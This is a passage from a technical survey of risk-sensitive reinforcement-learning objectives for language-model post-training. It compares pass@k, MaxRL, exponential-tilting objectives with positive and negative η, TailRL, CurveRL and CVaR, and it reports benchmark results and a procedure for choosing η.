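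Pass@8 gives almost no weight to a prompt that the model solves half the time, because eight attempts already solve it 99.6% of the time. That is appropriate if the deployed model always gets eight attempts and something can pick out the right one. But if users see only the first answer, it is wrong half the time on such a prompt, and pass@8 gives training little reason to improve it.

With a KL penalty, this difference shows up in the final policy. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that the best policy for penalised pass@k has the same form as the one for penalised expected reward, but with β divided by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the best policy's own pass rate. With k = 8 and β = 0.5, a pass rate of 1% rises to 20%, while a pass rate of 50% rises to only 52%. The same argument applies to the exponential objective, with c(p) replacing the pass@k weight, and gives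 the 17% and 75% reported earlier for η = 2. A moderate η therefore helps the hard prompt nearly as much as pass@8 does, and helps the half-solved prompt much more.

### Steeper weights and the cost in noise

In *RL2ML*, Zheng (2026) instead uses the weight p^(−γ) to connect expected reward to MaxRL. γ = 0 gives expected reward, γ = 1 gives MaxRL, and values above 1 favour hard prompts more strongly than MaxRL does. For a given group size, Zheng truncates this weight much as MaxRL does and derives an unbiased estimator for the truncated version.

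Before the baseline is applied, each group's update is the average of ∇log π(y) over its correct responses, multiplied by a scale that depends on how many there are. The scale is 1 when every response is correct. For a group with one correct response in 32, it is 0.03 at γ = 0, 0.2 at γ = 0.5, 1 at γ = 1 and 16.5 at γ = 2. When γ is above 1, the groups with the fewest correct responses therefore get the largest scales, and their averages are also the noisiest. For K, the scale is p̂/(p̂ + δ), which is 0.17 for this group at η = 2. It stays below 1 for every positive η, so the exponential objective approaches MaxRL's treatment of rare successes but never goes beyond it.

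Zheng proves that the noise comes from the random number of correct responses and from the differences between those responses. In the worked example, both kinds of noise grow with γ, and they grow faster at low pass rates. Zheng also warns against comparing objectives at the same learning rate, because a larger γ makes the steps longer, and that alone may explain an apparent advantage. The same warning applies to comparisons between values of η. When step lengths are equal, the best γ depends on the evaluation metric, on how easily training can change each prompt's pass rate, and on the noise. The paper is theoretical and reports no language-model training, so it does not show which γ works best in practice.

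Multi-Moment Policy Optimization, the method introduced in *Beyond the Mean*, provides some evidence. It minimises the sum of the first T moments of the failure probability 1 − p, giving each moment the same coefficient. This is equivalent to minimising the expected number of attempts until the first success, with the count capped at T + 1. The weight on a prompt is

1 + 2(1 − p) + 3(1 − p)² + … + T(1 − p)^(T−1)

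which tends to 1/p² as T grows. It is the same as Zheng's truncated weight at γ = 2. With T = 4, however, the weight can never exceed 10, and a prompt with pass rate 1/16 counts 7.7 times as much as one with pass rate 15/16. That places it between C at η = 2 and exact MaxRL.

With T = 4, Qwen3-4B-Base reached an average accuracy of 47.6% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.0% for GRPO and 45.9% for pass@k training. Average pass@16 was 66.2%, compared with 62.2% for GRPO. The 1.7B model gained only 0.8 points of accuracy over GRPO, which is weak evidence because the scores come from the checkpoint with the best benchmark average. Values of T above 4 did substantially worse. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of estimating higher moments from a group of eight, which fits Zheng's analysis of noise.

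### From right-or-wrong to graded rewards

MaxRL needs rewards of 0 or 1, whereas the exponential objective accepts any number. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend MaxRL to graded rewards by converting each reward into many right-or-wrong ones. For rewards between 0 and 1, a response passes the threshold τ if its reward is above τ. Averaging the probability of passing over all thresholds gives the expected reward. Their method, TailRL, maximises the average logarithm of that probability:

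∫ log P(r > τ) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

Each threshold τ gets a weight of 1/P(r > τ), so thresholds that the policy rarely passes get more weight. If rewards are only 0 or 1, every threshold below 1 defines the same event, and the objective is again log p. The gradient is the same sum as MaxRL's, with pass@k replaced by the expected highest reward among k responses.

To estimate the gradient, TailRL splits one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the responses that pass it, then sums each response's credit over all thresholds. In the earlier group with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, all four responses share the credit up to 0.2, three share it from 0.2 to 0.4, two share it from 0.4 to 0.5, and the best response gets all of it from 0.5 to 0.9. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of −0.18, −0.11, −0.06 and 0.34, which are almost proportional to the exponential advantages at η = 2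 (−0.26, −0.14, −0.06 and 0.47).

Doubling all the rewards doubles TailRL's advantages and keeps their proportions, while under the exponential objective it turns η = 2 into an effective η of 4. TailRL has no risk parameter to retune when the grader's scale changes, but the developer also has no direct way to choose how strongly to favour the best responses, except by transforming the rewards.

TailRL's most striking result comes from a task in which Qwen3-1.7B rewrote slow C++ programs. The reward was the speed-up if the new program passed its tests and 0 otherwise, so copying the original earned a reward of 1 without risk. GRPO and RLOO converged to copying, with over 98% of programs correct and an average reward just below 1. TailRL produced more incorrect programs but raised the average reward to 2.92. Its best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the original on average, while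 the best attempts under GRPO and RLOO were no faster than the original. On a task that required clicking the right part of a screenshot, TailRL's single-attempt accuracy was similar to RLOO's, but it needed only 4 to 8 attempts to match RLOO's accuracy with 1,024. Ramasubramanian and colleagues did not include the exponential objective among their baselines, so these results do not show whether it or TailRL is better on graded rewards.

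### Hopeless prompts and learnable ones

All the weights in the table depend only on a prompt's pass rate, which Sun and colleagues see as a basic limitation. Early in training, most pass rates are close to zero. Some of these prompts are almost within the model's reach and others are far beyond it, yet they get nearly the same weight. The same happens late in training among prompts with pass rates close to 1. Sun and colleagues call this weight collapse.

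The criticism fits the exponential objective well. At η = 2, c(p) is 3.17 for a prompt the model solves once in 1,000 attempts and 3.00 for one it solves once in 100. The criticism fits exact MaxRL less well, because MaxRL weights prompts by 1/p, which gives these two weights of 1,000 and 100. With only eight sampled responses per prompt, though, the model will usually get none right on either prompt, and training will skip both.

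CurveRL replaces a prompt's pass rate with its rank among recent pass rates. Let F(p) be the share of recent prompts with a pass rate of at most p, and f(p) the density of pass rates near p. CurveRL maximises the average of log F(p), which gives each prompt a weight of f(p)/F(p). A prompt therefore gets more weight if its pass rate ranks low or if many other prompts have similar pass rates. CurveRL estimates F and f from the last ten batches, leaving out groups of responses that were all right or all wrong. If pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(p) would equal p and the weight would be 1/p, as in MaxRL.

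Sun and colleagues trained two models on about 53,000 mathematics problems with groups of eight, changing only the weighting rule. These are the average scores over five benchmarks, in per cent:

| Method | 1.7B pass@1 | 1.7B pass@64 | 4B pass@1 | 4B pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.5 | 33.8 | 16.5 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 16.1 | 32.6 | 25.1 | 43.7 |
| MaxRL | 16.9 | 37.7 | 26.4 | 48.7 |
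| CurveRL | 17.1 | 39.9 | 26.7 | 53.4 |

CurveRL beats MaxRL by only 0.2 to 0.3 points at one attempt but by 2.2 to 4.7 points at 64. For both models, MaxRL, whose weight depends on the pass rate alone, already achieved more than half of CurveRL's gain in pass@64 over GRPO. On a partly different set of benchmarks, changing the estimation window from ten batches to one or fifty lowered the 1.7B model's pass@64 from 44.5% to about 42%.

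CurveRL only partly answers the objection. F and f are fixed during each update, so two prompts with the same measured pass rate get the same weight, even if the model is about to solve one and has no prospect of solving the other. The method adjusts the weights to the current distribution of pass rates, which can increase the differences in weight where many prompts have similar pass rates. Giving different weights to prompts with equal pass rates would require more information, such as how much a training step on each would help. Sun and colleagues suggest defining the weights over the prompts themselves to capture this, but say the computation is generally intractable.

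## Choosing a positive η for reasoning and discovery

Developers who want a risk-seeking objective have set η in three ways. RS-GRPO keeps one value throughout training, TTT-Discover recalculates η for every group of responses, and StepRS-GRPO, from October 2026, lowers it as a model fills in its text. RS-GRPO and StepRS-GRPO were tested on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, but with different kinds of language model. TTT-Discover was tested on single problems with graded rewards. A value that worked in one setting is therefore only a first guess in another.

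### How far one update moves the best response

In the 100-action task, Jiang and colleagues found that the policy reached the best action only when η was 4 or more, but that raising η beyond a certain point slowed learning. Each update used 16 sampled actions and a learning rate of 0.1.

Their three lemmas about a single exact update fit this pattern: ordinary training can lower the best action's probability, a large enough η always raises it, and past some threshold a larger η raises it by less. The policy from the gradient section, with 1% probability on a response worth 1, 90% on one worth 0.6 and 9% on one worth 0, shows all three effects. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update on C changes the probability of the best response by these proportions:

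| η | Change in the best response's probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.32% |
| 2 | −0.12% |
| 4 | +0.03% |
| 8 | +0.39% |
| 16 | +0.97% |
| 32 | +0.56% |
| 64 | +0.28% |

For this policy, the proof guarantees that η = log(100)/0.4, or about 11.5, is large enough. The best response already gains at η = 4, so the formula is conservative.

Above about η = 20, doubling η roughly halves the update, which a developer can cancel by doubling the learning rate.

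Sampling causes a problem that changing the learning rate can't fix. A group of 16 samples contains the response with 1% probability only 15% of the time. In most other groups, the response with reward 0.6 has the highest reward, so the update favours it whatever η is.

### RS-GRPO on mathematics problems

Jiang and colleagues then trained five language models on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, using groups of 16 and no KL penalty. They tested each model on six benchmarks, with 1,024 sampled responses per problem on five of them and 32 on the sixth, MATH500. Besides GRPO, they compared RS-GRPO with three methods that train pass@k directly, from Sadegh Mahdavi's team, from Zhipeng Chen's, and from Christian Walder and Deep Karkhanis. The last scored below GRPO on the 1.5B model, with 16.7% for pass@1 and 36.6% for pass@32, and the table below leaves it out. These are average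 scores for pass@1 and pass@32, in per cent:

| Model and training set | GRPO | RS-GRPO, η = 2 | Mahdavi | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 | 20.4 / 42.3 | 20.9 / 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 | 26.2 / 51.0 | 26.3 / 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 | 22.9 / 44.8 | 24.4 / 45.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 | – | – |

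RS-GRPO beat GRPO at 32 attempts in every row, and it exceeded or nearly matched GRPO's single-attempt accuracy. On the 7B model, the Mahdavi and Chen methods beat RS-GRPO at 32 attempts but did worse at one. Someone who can check 32 answers would, on this evidence, prefer the Mahdavi and Chen methods.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the pass@1 difference to prompts the model mostly solves. With k = 4 and groups of 16, pass@k training gives a prompt little or no weight once more than about three-quarters of its responses are correct, whereas RS-GRPO at η = 2 keeps training on it. They chose k = 4 because its largest total advantage per prompt was similar to that of η = 2. They did not tune k for pass@32, so a different k might change the comparison.

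Five of the six benchmarks are also small, with only 30 or 40 problems each, so fully solving one more problem in a set of 30 raises the six-benchmark average by about 0.6 points. The 3-point gain on the 7B model with DeepMath therefore equals roughly five more problems solved. Similar gains on other models and training sets make it more believable.

The changes on individual problems fit the theory. On the five small benchmarks, 8% of the prompts that the GRPO model never solved had a pass rate of up to 40% after RS-GRPO, and only 3% changed in the opposite direction. Among the easiest prompts, 3% went from always solved to sometimes missed, and 1% went the other way. With risk-seeking training, the model solved some additional hard problems but became slightly less reliable on easy ones, which is why pass@1 rose less than pass@32.

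At larger numbers of attempts, the results depend on the model. Jiang and colleagues set η to 8 for these tests. On the Qwen2.5-Math models and Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO fell below the untrained model beyond 256 attempts, while RS-GRPO stayed above it. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RS-GRPO also fell below the untrained model, though it still beat GRPO. Jiang and colleagues suspect this happened because the best policy was too far from where training began.

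Training lowered the Llama model's pass@32 on MATH500 even with η = 2. It was 89.6% before training, 78.4% after GRPO and 83.8% after RS-GRPO, so a positive η reduced the drop but didn't prevent it.

In experiments with η = 0, 2, 4 and 8 on the two Qwen2.5-Math models, models trained with larger η solved more of the training problems at least once, but their average training reward rose more slowly. The paper recommends η = 2, which raised pass@1 by 1 to 2 points on the 7B model while keeping most of the gain in pass@32. The policy's entropy was lowest at η = 0 but did not rise steadily with η, so entropy alone is a poor guide to whether η is large enough.

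They also tried starting with a large η and reducing it, switching to expected reward partway through, and using a larger η on harder prompts. None of these beat a fixed η of 2 on pass@1. This is a reason to try a constant η first when rewards are right-or-wrong.

### A different η for every group

A constant η is harder to choose in discovery tasks because the spread of rewards changes during training. TTT-Discover trains a model on a single problem and keeps its past solutions in a buffer. At each step it picks eight starting solutions, favouring those that have led to high rewards but also giving some weight to those it has rarely picked. The model then writes 64 attempted improvements on each. Over 50 steps it writes 25,600 responses, at a cost of about $500.

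Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a large η made training unstable early on, when a few responses far outscored the rest. Later in training, a small η made the advantages vanish. In the group with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the best response has an advantage of 0.94 under K at η = 2. If the rewards narrow to 0.47, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.54, its advantage drops to 0.08, and a KL penalty of fixed size then has much more influence relative to the reward.

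Their solution is to fix how strongly the weights concentrate and let η follow from that. In a group of N responses, tilting gives response i the probability

q_i = exp(ηr_i) / [exp(ηr_1) + … + exp(ηr_N)]

The program increases η from zero until the KL divergence of q from equal probabilities is ln 2, about 0.69:

Σ q_i·log(N·q_i) = ln 2

The budget allows about as much concentration as discarding half the responses and giving the rest equal probability, which would produce the same divergence. *S³* (2026), a paper on search with diffusion language models, states that the tilted distribution has the highest average reward of all distributions within a given KL divergence of the original.

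For the rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.14 at η = 2 and 1.11 at η = 8. Repeatedly halving the interval between them leads to η = 4.97. TTT-Discover then computes leave-one-out advantages:

| Reward | Tilted probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | −0.92 |
| 0.4 | 7% | −0.79 |
| 0.5 | 11% | −0.63 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 10.9 |

For the bunched-up group, the rule gives η = 49.7 and exactly the same advantages as for the first group. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to every reward, never changes the advantages. If the best response in the first group had earned 1.9, η would have been 1.67, and that response would have had 81% of the tilted probability.

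This saves the developer from retuning η when the grader's units change, but it discards information about how much the scores differ. A tiny lead produces as strong an update as a large one, even if the tiny lead is only noise in a timing measurement.

### When responses tie for the top reward

For some groups, no finite η meets the budget of ln 2. Suppose m of the N responses share the highest reward. As η grows, the tilted distribution approaches equal probability on those m responses, and its divergence rises towards log(N/m) without reaching it. The divergence can therefore equal ln 2 only if m is less than N/2. If m is exactly N/2, η would have to be infinite, and if m is larger, even an infinite η would not be enough. Riaz and colleagues overlook these ties when they say that a solution exists whenever the rewards are not all equal.

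With right-or-wrong rewards, ties are unavoidable. In a group of eight, the rule gives these values:

| Correct responses | η |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3.1 |
| 4 to 7 | no finite solution |

A prompt that the model solves at least half the time will often fall in the last row, and the η it then gets depends on the implementation. Riaz and colleagues search for η between 0 and a million. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), which trains a small model with the same rule, uses the upper limit of its search range when no η in that range reaches the target.

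Even with such a large η, the advantages stay bounded if two or more responses tie for the top score. With six correct responses out of eight, each correct response gets a leave-one-out advantage of 0.4 and each failure gets −1. But with graded rewards, a response that scores 0.99 when the top score is 1 gets −1, the same as one that scores 0, so the developer loses the gradual weighting that made the exponential objective attractive.

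Yuksekgonul and colleagues restrict TTT-Discover to continuous rewards and leave right-or-wrong rewards to future work. Continuous rewards can also tie, for instance when many responses return the same known solution, so logging how often the search hits its limit is useful.

### What TTT-Discover found, and what the ablation shows

TTT-Discover used the open model gpt-oss-120b and improved on several of the best results known when the paper appeared in January 2026. It lowered an upper bound in a combinatorics problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876. Its code for an operation on an H100 graphics processor ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a programming competition. It did not beat the best human on a second processor-programming task, and its bound for one of two autocorrelation inequalities was slightly worse than the existing one.

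These results measure the whole system, and sampling alone sometimes did well. Drawing 25,600 responses from the untrained model also improved the Erdős bound, to 0.380906. To separate the parts, Yuksekgonul and colleagues changed one or two at a time on the H100 task:

| Training objective | Starting solutions | Best runtime (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adaptive η | from the buffer | 1,203 |
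| Exponential, η = 2 | from the buffer | 1,484 |
| Expected reward | from the buffer | 1,986 |
| No training | from the buffer | 2,061 |
| Exponential, adaptive η | none | 5,274 |
| No training | none | 5,352 |

The full method's 1,203 here comes from the paper's own timing program, not the competition's. Reusing earlier solutions made the largest difference in the table, and without it even training with an adaptive η barely beat plain sampling. When earlier solutions were reused, expected-reward training improved on no training by only 4%, while the two exponential runs improved by 28% and 42%.

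Each figure is the fastest program from one run, so a single lucky response could change it. A simpler rule for choosing starting solutions reached 1,329, helped by what Yuksekgonul and colleagues call an early lucky kernel. The 4% difference is almost no evidence about expected reward in general. The gap between adaptive and constant η is larger, and in their plots the constant run improves more slowly late in training, as we would expect from the shrinking-advantage argument.

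The comparison still doesn't show that η has to adapt. The experiment tested only one constant, η = 2, which came from mathematics problems with rewards of 0 and 1. Here the reward was proportional to the inverse of the runtime, and rescaling it would have changed the effect of η = 2. The paper acknowledges that a better constant, or a schedule designed for this task, might have matched the adaptive rule. The experiment supports the adaptive rule as a way to avoid tuning η, but only on one task.

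### Adding disagreement between models

In May 2026, Riaz and colleagues kept the adaptive η but changed the training signal. Their method, UG-TTT, trains five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on top of one frozen model. It measures how much the adapters' predictions for each token disagree. If all five give the same two tokens equal probability, the measure is zero, because they agree that either token could come next. If each is nearly certain but they predict different tokens, the measure is high.

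Each response's score is the average disagreement over its most disputed 7% of tokens. UG-TTT standardises this score within the group and adds it to the advantage after multiplying it by

0.1 · min(η/2, 10) · (average size of the group's advantages)

The adaptive η grows as rewards become more similar, which Riaz and colleagues treat as a sign that the policy is narrowing. The exploration bonus then grows too. Another term in the loss keeps the adapters from becoming identical.

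This use of η brings back the dependence on reward units that the budget had removed. For rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, η is 4.97 and the product of the first two factors is 0.25. Dividing all the rewards by 10 raises η to 49.7 and the product to its cap of 1, so the disagreement bonus quadruples while the reward advantages stay the same. Dividing η by a typical value for the task, instead of always by 2, would avoid this.

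Riaz and colleagues compared the method with TTT-Discover on Qwen3-8B, using only 384 responses per run. These are the highest rewards:

| Task | TTT-Discover | UG-TTT |
|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | 0.6381 | 0.6406 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8532 | 0.8563 |
| Packing 26 circles | 2.6302 | 2.6359 |
| Erdős overlap | 2.6174 | 2.6167 |

The gains are below 0.5% and come from one run per setting. On the second inequality, the result also depends on turning off an option that cut some responses short, a choice made after seeing that UG-TTT reached only 0.8415, below the baseline, with the option on.

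The evidence that UG-TTT preserves variety is stronger. By the end of training, a single family of algorithms made up 82% to 93% of the baseline's correct responses, while at least three families remained under UG-TTT on every task. Removing the term that keeps the adapters apart reduced disagreement to almost nothing, and the circle-packing score dropped back to 2.6302. So a large η did not stop TTT-Discover from settling on one approach. The exponential objective gives more weight to high rewards, and if one family earns them, training will concentrate on that family.

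### Lowering η as the text fills in

StepRS-GRPO varies η within a single response. Yu and colleagues designed it for diffusion language models. Their two main ones, SDAR-1.7B and SDAR-4B, fill in masked text in blocks of four tokens. If u is the fraction of the current block that is still masked, then

η(u) = η_min + (η_max − η_min)·u

with η_min set to half of η_max. For SDAR-4B, η_max is 1.5. Tokens revealed when the block is fully masked get η = 1.5, and those revealed when one position remains get 0.94. The schedule starts again with each block, so η does not fall steadily over the response or over the course of training.

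The rewards are binary, so η only scales each prompt's ordinary advantages. On a prompt that the model solves once in 16 attempts, the multiplier falls from 1.91 to 1.51 as a block fills in. On one it solves 15 times in 16, the multiplier rises from 0.54 to 0.67. Early decisions in a block therefore count more than later ones on hard prompts and less on easy prompts.

With groups of 16 responses, StepRS-GRPO beat GRPO on all four mathematics benchmarks at every number of attempts from 1 to 64. On AIME 2025, SDAR-1.7B's score rose from 2.4% to 8.3% with one attempt. SDAR-4B's score rose by 1.9 points with one attempt and by 10.0 points with 64.

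Most of that improvement comes from using a positive η rather than from scheduling it. On AIME 2025, SDAR-4B scored 0.5 points higher with the schedule than with a constant η of 1.5 at one attempt, and 2.2 points higher at 64 attempts. The test has 30 problems, so 2.2 points is less than one problem.

Three controls on SDAR-4B looked at where the remaining gain comes from:

- Giving every token of a prompt the same average multiplier lowered the scores in all 28 comparisons, made up of four benchmarks at seven numbers of attempts. This favours varying the weight within a block over varying it only between prompts.
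- Reversing the schedule, while keeping the total weight the same, also lowered all 28 scores. The loss was about 5.6 points on both AIME tests at 64 attempts. The reversed run also used a somewhat lower range of η, so direction was not the only difference.
- Rescaling the advantages to GRPO's overall size kept pass@1 within 0.24 points of the original method, and the scores still beat GRPO's everywhere. Larger advantages therefore don't explain the gain.

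Reversing the schedule lowers performance by a surprisingly large amount, given that the two schedules' multipliers differ by less than 30% on the prompt with one success in 16, and that a constant η of 1.5 lowers performance far less. Some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs, which Yu and colleagues did not measure because their three repeats sample new answers from the same trained model.

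They also chose the schedules and checkpoints by their evaluation scores. Using each method's best checkpoint makes the comparison fairer but inflates all the scores. For SDAR-4B they compared seven schedules with four constants, so the schedules had more chances to score highest by luck. They no longer had the original run configurations and reconstructed part of the set-up from memory. These problems weaken the case for the schedule much more than the case for a positive η, because the schedule's margin over a constant is small.

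Yu and colleagues suggest starting at η = −log(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the untrained model's average pass rate. Tilting divides the odds of failure by exp(η), so this value reduces those odds by a fraction p̄. For SDAR-4B, p̄ was about 0.66, which gives η ≈ 1.08. A schedule starting there scored within 0.47 points of the chosen schedule on a single attempt.

There is no clear reason why these two quantities should be equal, and the paper describes the formula only as a starting point for a search. When the average pass rate is 5%, the formula gives η = 0.05, which is nearly ordinary training, even though developers often want more exploration on such hard problems. The paper's smaller models did use lower values, with η_max at 1.0 for SDAR-1.7B and 0.5 for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but three models from two families are too few to establish a rule.

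### A procedure for setting η

Sun and colleagues note that researchers in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning have never agreed on one best measure of risk, so the choice of η has to start from what the developer wants. The steps below combine experimental results with the arithmetic of the objective, but nobody has tested them as a whole.

1. Decide how many attempts the finished system will get. If users see one answer, compare η = 0 with values around 1 or 2, and keep a positive value only if pass@1 holds up. If a checker can pick from many answers, judge by pass@k at that number of attempts and include a method that trains pass@k directly. If only the single best solution matters, ignore the average and track the highest reward.

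2. Write down the reward scale. For rewards of 0 and 1, try 1, 2, 4 and 8. If a correct answer earns 100, divide those values by 100.

3. For right-or-wrong rewards, use the group size to limit the search. When one response in a group of N is correct, its exponential weight reaches half of its maximum, N, at η = log(N − 1). That is 1.9 for a group of 8, 2.7 for 16 and 4.1 for 64. Values far above this add little emphasis on rare successes, and a larger group would help more.

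4. For graded rewards, decide what improvement matters. A response that scores Δ higher than another gets exp(ηΔ) times its weight, so η = 2.3/Δ makes the ratio 10. If an improvement of 0.1 matters, that gives η = 23. Then check the weights on real groups. If one response regularly takes nearly all the weight, lower η or sample more responses, especially if the grader makes mistakes.

5. If the spread of rewards will change a lot during training, as it does in discovery, use the KL budget. Set an upper limit on η, give groups with equal rewards zero advantage, and count the groups that hit the limit. If many do, because responses tie for the top reward, switch to a fixed η. The median of the values that the budget gave on groups without such ties is a reasonable guess for that constant.

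6. Tune the learning rate separately for each η, since η also changes the size of the updates. Choose η and the checkpoint on one set of problems and report results on another. Repeat the best setting and η = 0 with several training seeds before trusting a difference of a point or two. Try a schedule only after a constant has clearly beaten η = 0.

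## Choosing a negative η to avoid rare bad outputs

RS-GRPO, TTT-Discover and StepRS-GRPO all use a positive η to help a model reach its best answers. Some developers worry instead about a model's worst answers. A chatbot that gives good medical advice 999 times and dangerous advice once has a high average score, so ordinary training does little to remove the dangerous answer. Maximising the certainty equivalent C(η) at a negative η gives up some average reward to make very low rewards rarer. Maximising K itself at a negative η would favour low rewards.

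### Equal average harm

Suppose a grader gives each response a harm score, and the reward is minus that score. A steady policy scores 0.1 on every response. An erratic policy scores 0 on 99% of its responses and 10 on the other 1%. Both average 0.1, so expected reward doesn't distinguish between them.

| η | Steady policy's C | Erratic policy's C | Tilted probability of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
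| 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 1% |
| −0.1 | −0.10 | −0.17 | 3% |
| −0.3 | −0.10 | −0.58 | 17% |
| −0.5 | −0.10 | −1.81 | 60% |
| −1 | −0.10 | −5.40 | 99.6% |

The erratic policy's C shows how much steady harm a developer with that η would accept to avoid the failures. At η = −0.5, they would prefer any policy with a steady harm score below 1.81, which is 18 times the erratic policy's average. At η = −1, C is sensitive almost only to the failures' rewards, so raising the reward of every harmless response by 0.5 would add only about 0.002 to C.

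This gives a way to choose η. If a failure of severity s is rare enough, C counts its harm

[exp(|η|s) − 1] / (|η|s)

times over. The multiplier is 1.7 when |η|s = 1, 6.4 when it is 3, and about 2,200 when it is 10. A developer who wants a failure of severity 10 to count roughly six times could start at η = −0.3, where the exact figure for the erratic policy is 5.8. Because the multiplier climbs so steeply, s should be the worst score the grader can give, not a typical bad one.

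### What the gradient does with a failure

Suppose four responses have rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and −5, and η = −2. The failure, with reward −5, has an exponential weight of 4.0, the maximum for a group of four, and the others have almost none. The advantages under C are −1.50 for the failure and 0.50 for each of the other three. The update makes the failure less likely but barely distinguishes the best response from the third best. Ordinary training gives the best response an advantage of 1.65 and the third best an advantage of 1.25.

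If the fourth reward is 0.9 instead of −5, the advantages at η = −2 are all within 0.03 of the ordinary ones, so the model learns about quality mainly from groups without a failure.

A failure that never appears in a sample contributes nothing. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand failure at least once, a developer needs about 3,000 responses, and for a one-in-a-million failure, about 3 million. Making η more negative does not help, since it only increases the weight of failures already sampled. Missing failures also make the estimate of C too optimistic, a bias that Sadana and colleagues describe. Prompts that provoke failures are therefore at least as important as the value of η.

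### Conditional value at risk

Most work on tail risk in language-model fine-tuning instead uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes, known in finance as Expected Shortfall. Failures make up one-fifth of the worst 5% of the erratic policy's responses, so its CVaR is −2 at α = 5%. It is −1 at α = 10% and −10 at α = 1%.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train with an equivalent form:

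CVaR = max over t of { t − E[max(t − r, 0)]/α }

The best t is the threshold that cuts off the worst fraction α. The earlier formula for C, which for a negative η is a maximum over a reference level m, works in a similar way. Both compare rewards with a reference level and subtract a penalty for falling short. CVaR's penalty grows in proportion to the shortfall, and it ignores how far a reward lies above the threshold. The exponential penalty grows much faster with the shortfall, and rewards above m earn a limited credit. The gradient of CVaR is

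∇CVaR = (1/α)·E[min(r − t, 0)·∇log π(y|x)]

so responses above the threshold drop out.

CVaR's main practical advantage is that it is easier to interpret. A manager or regulator can understand "the average of the worst 5%", and α doesn't need to change when the grader's scale does. CVaR is also less sensitive to extreme scores. If the erratic policy's failures score −20 instead of −10, its CVaR at 5% doubles to −4, while its C at η = −0.5 goes from −1.81 to −10.8. If we model each objective as an opponent reweighting the responses, CVaR limits the increase in any response's probability to a factor of 1/α, whereas the exponential objective sets no limit but imposes a KL penalty.

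The exponential objective is smooth and uses every response, whereas CVaR with α = 0.1 uses only about three of 32 responses per prompt. CVaR's threshold also puts a kink in its objective, so Liu and colleagues prove convergence only in a sense designed for non-smooth functions. A very negative η loses much of the exponential objective's advantage, because one response then dominates the group.

The exponential objective also distinguishes between tails that have the same average. For example, a third policy with a harm score of 2 on 5% of its responses and 0 on the rest has the same average harm (0.1) and the same CVaR at 5% (−2) as the erratic policy. At η = −1, however, its C is −0.28, while the erratic policy's is −5.40.

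With right-or-wrong rewards, CVaR on a single prompt equals 0 until the failure rate falls below α, so at α = 0.2 a prompt that the model passes 70% of the time gives no gradient. Under C at η = −2, every prompt with a pass rate between 0 and 1 contributes to the gradient, though hard prompts get less weight.

### What training on the tail has achieved

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, and GPT-2 to continue Wikipedia comments and web text without toxicity. In their main GPT-2 runs, each update starts with one response to each of 128 prompts. The first 30 updates use the whole batch so that the model sees enough good continuations. Later updates discard a growing share of the highest-scoring responses, until only the worst 40% remain for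 reviews and the worst 20% for Wikipedia comments.

Their tail score is the average reward on prompts whose own text is very negative or toxic. It therefore measures performance on hard prompts, which is not the same as the worst responses to a given prompt. These results come from one run each:

| Model and task | Objective | Tail reward | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, reviews | Expected reward | −1.51 | 1.01 | 22.1 |
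| GPT-J, reviews | CVaR | −1.11 | 1.24 | 23.0 |
| GPT-2, web text | Expected reward | 2.44 | 4.29 | 147.3 |
| GPT-2, web text | CVaR | 2.83 | 4.58 | 155.2 |

Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2 on reviews with three seeds. The tail reward rose from −1.16 to −0.44, but the standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.51, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Surprisingly, the average reward rose as well. Ordinary training maximizes the average directly, so if it ends with a lower average, it either stopped short of its optimum or stayed closer to the starting model. Both are plausible here, because the GPT-J runs covered only 70% of the training data and the CVaR method adjusts its KL penalty using only the low-scoring responses. The visible drawback was higher perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a fixed set of good text. Lowering α from 40% to 20% on the review task raised the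 average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to the responses for each prompt separately. They train one model that takes α as an input, so whoever deploys it can choose the level of caution later. A small network predicts the threshold t from the prompt and α. They tested Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B on movie reviews, web text and a safety dataset with 19 categories of harm, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the safety dataset only. For comparison, they used Chaudhary and colleagues' method to train separate models at fixed values of α. These are the Pythia-70M scores, from 64 responses per prompt, where higher is better:

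| Task | Responses scored | Fixed α = 0.1 | Fixed α = 0.9 | α as an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety dataset | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
| Safety dataset | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.19 |
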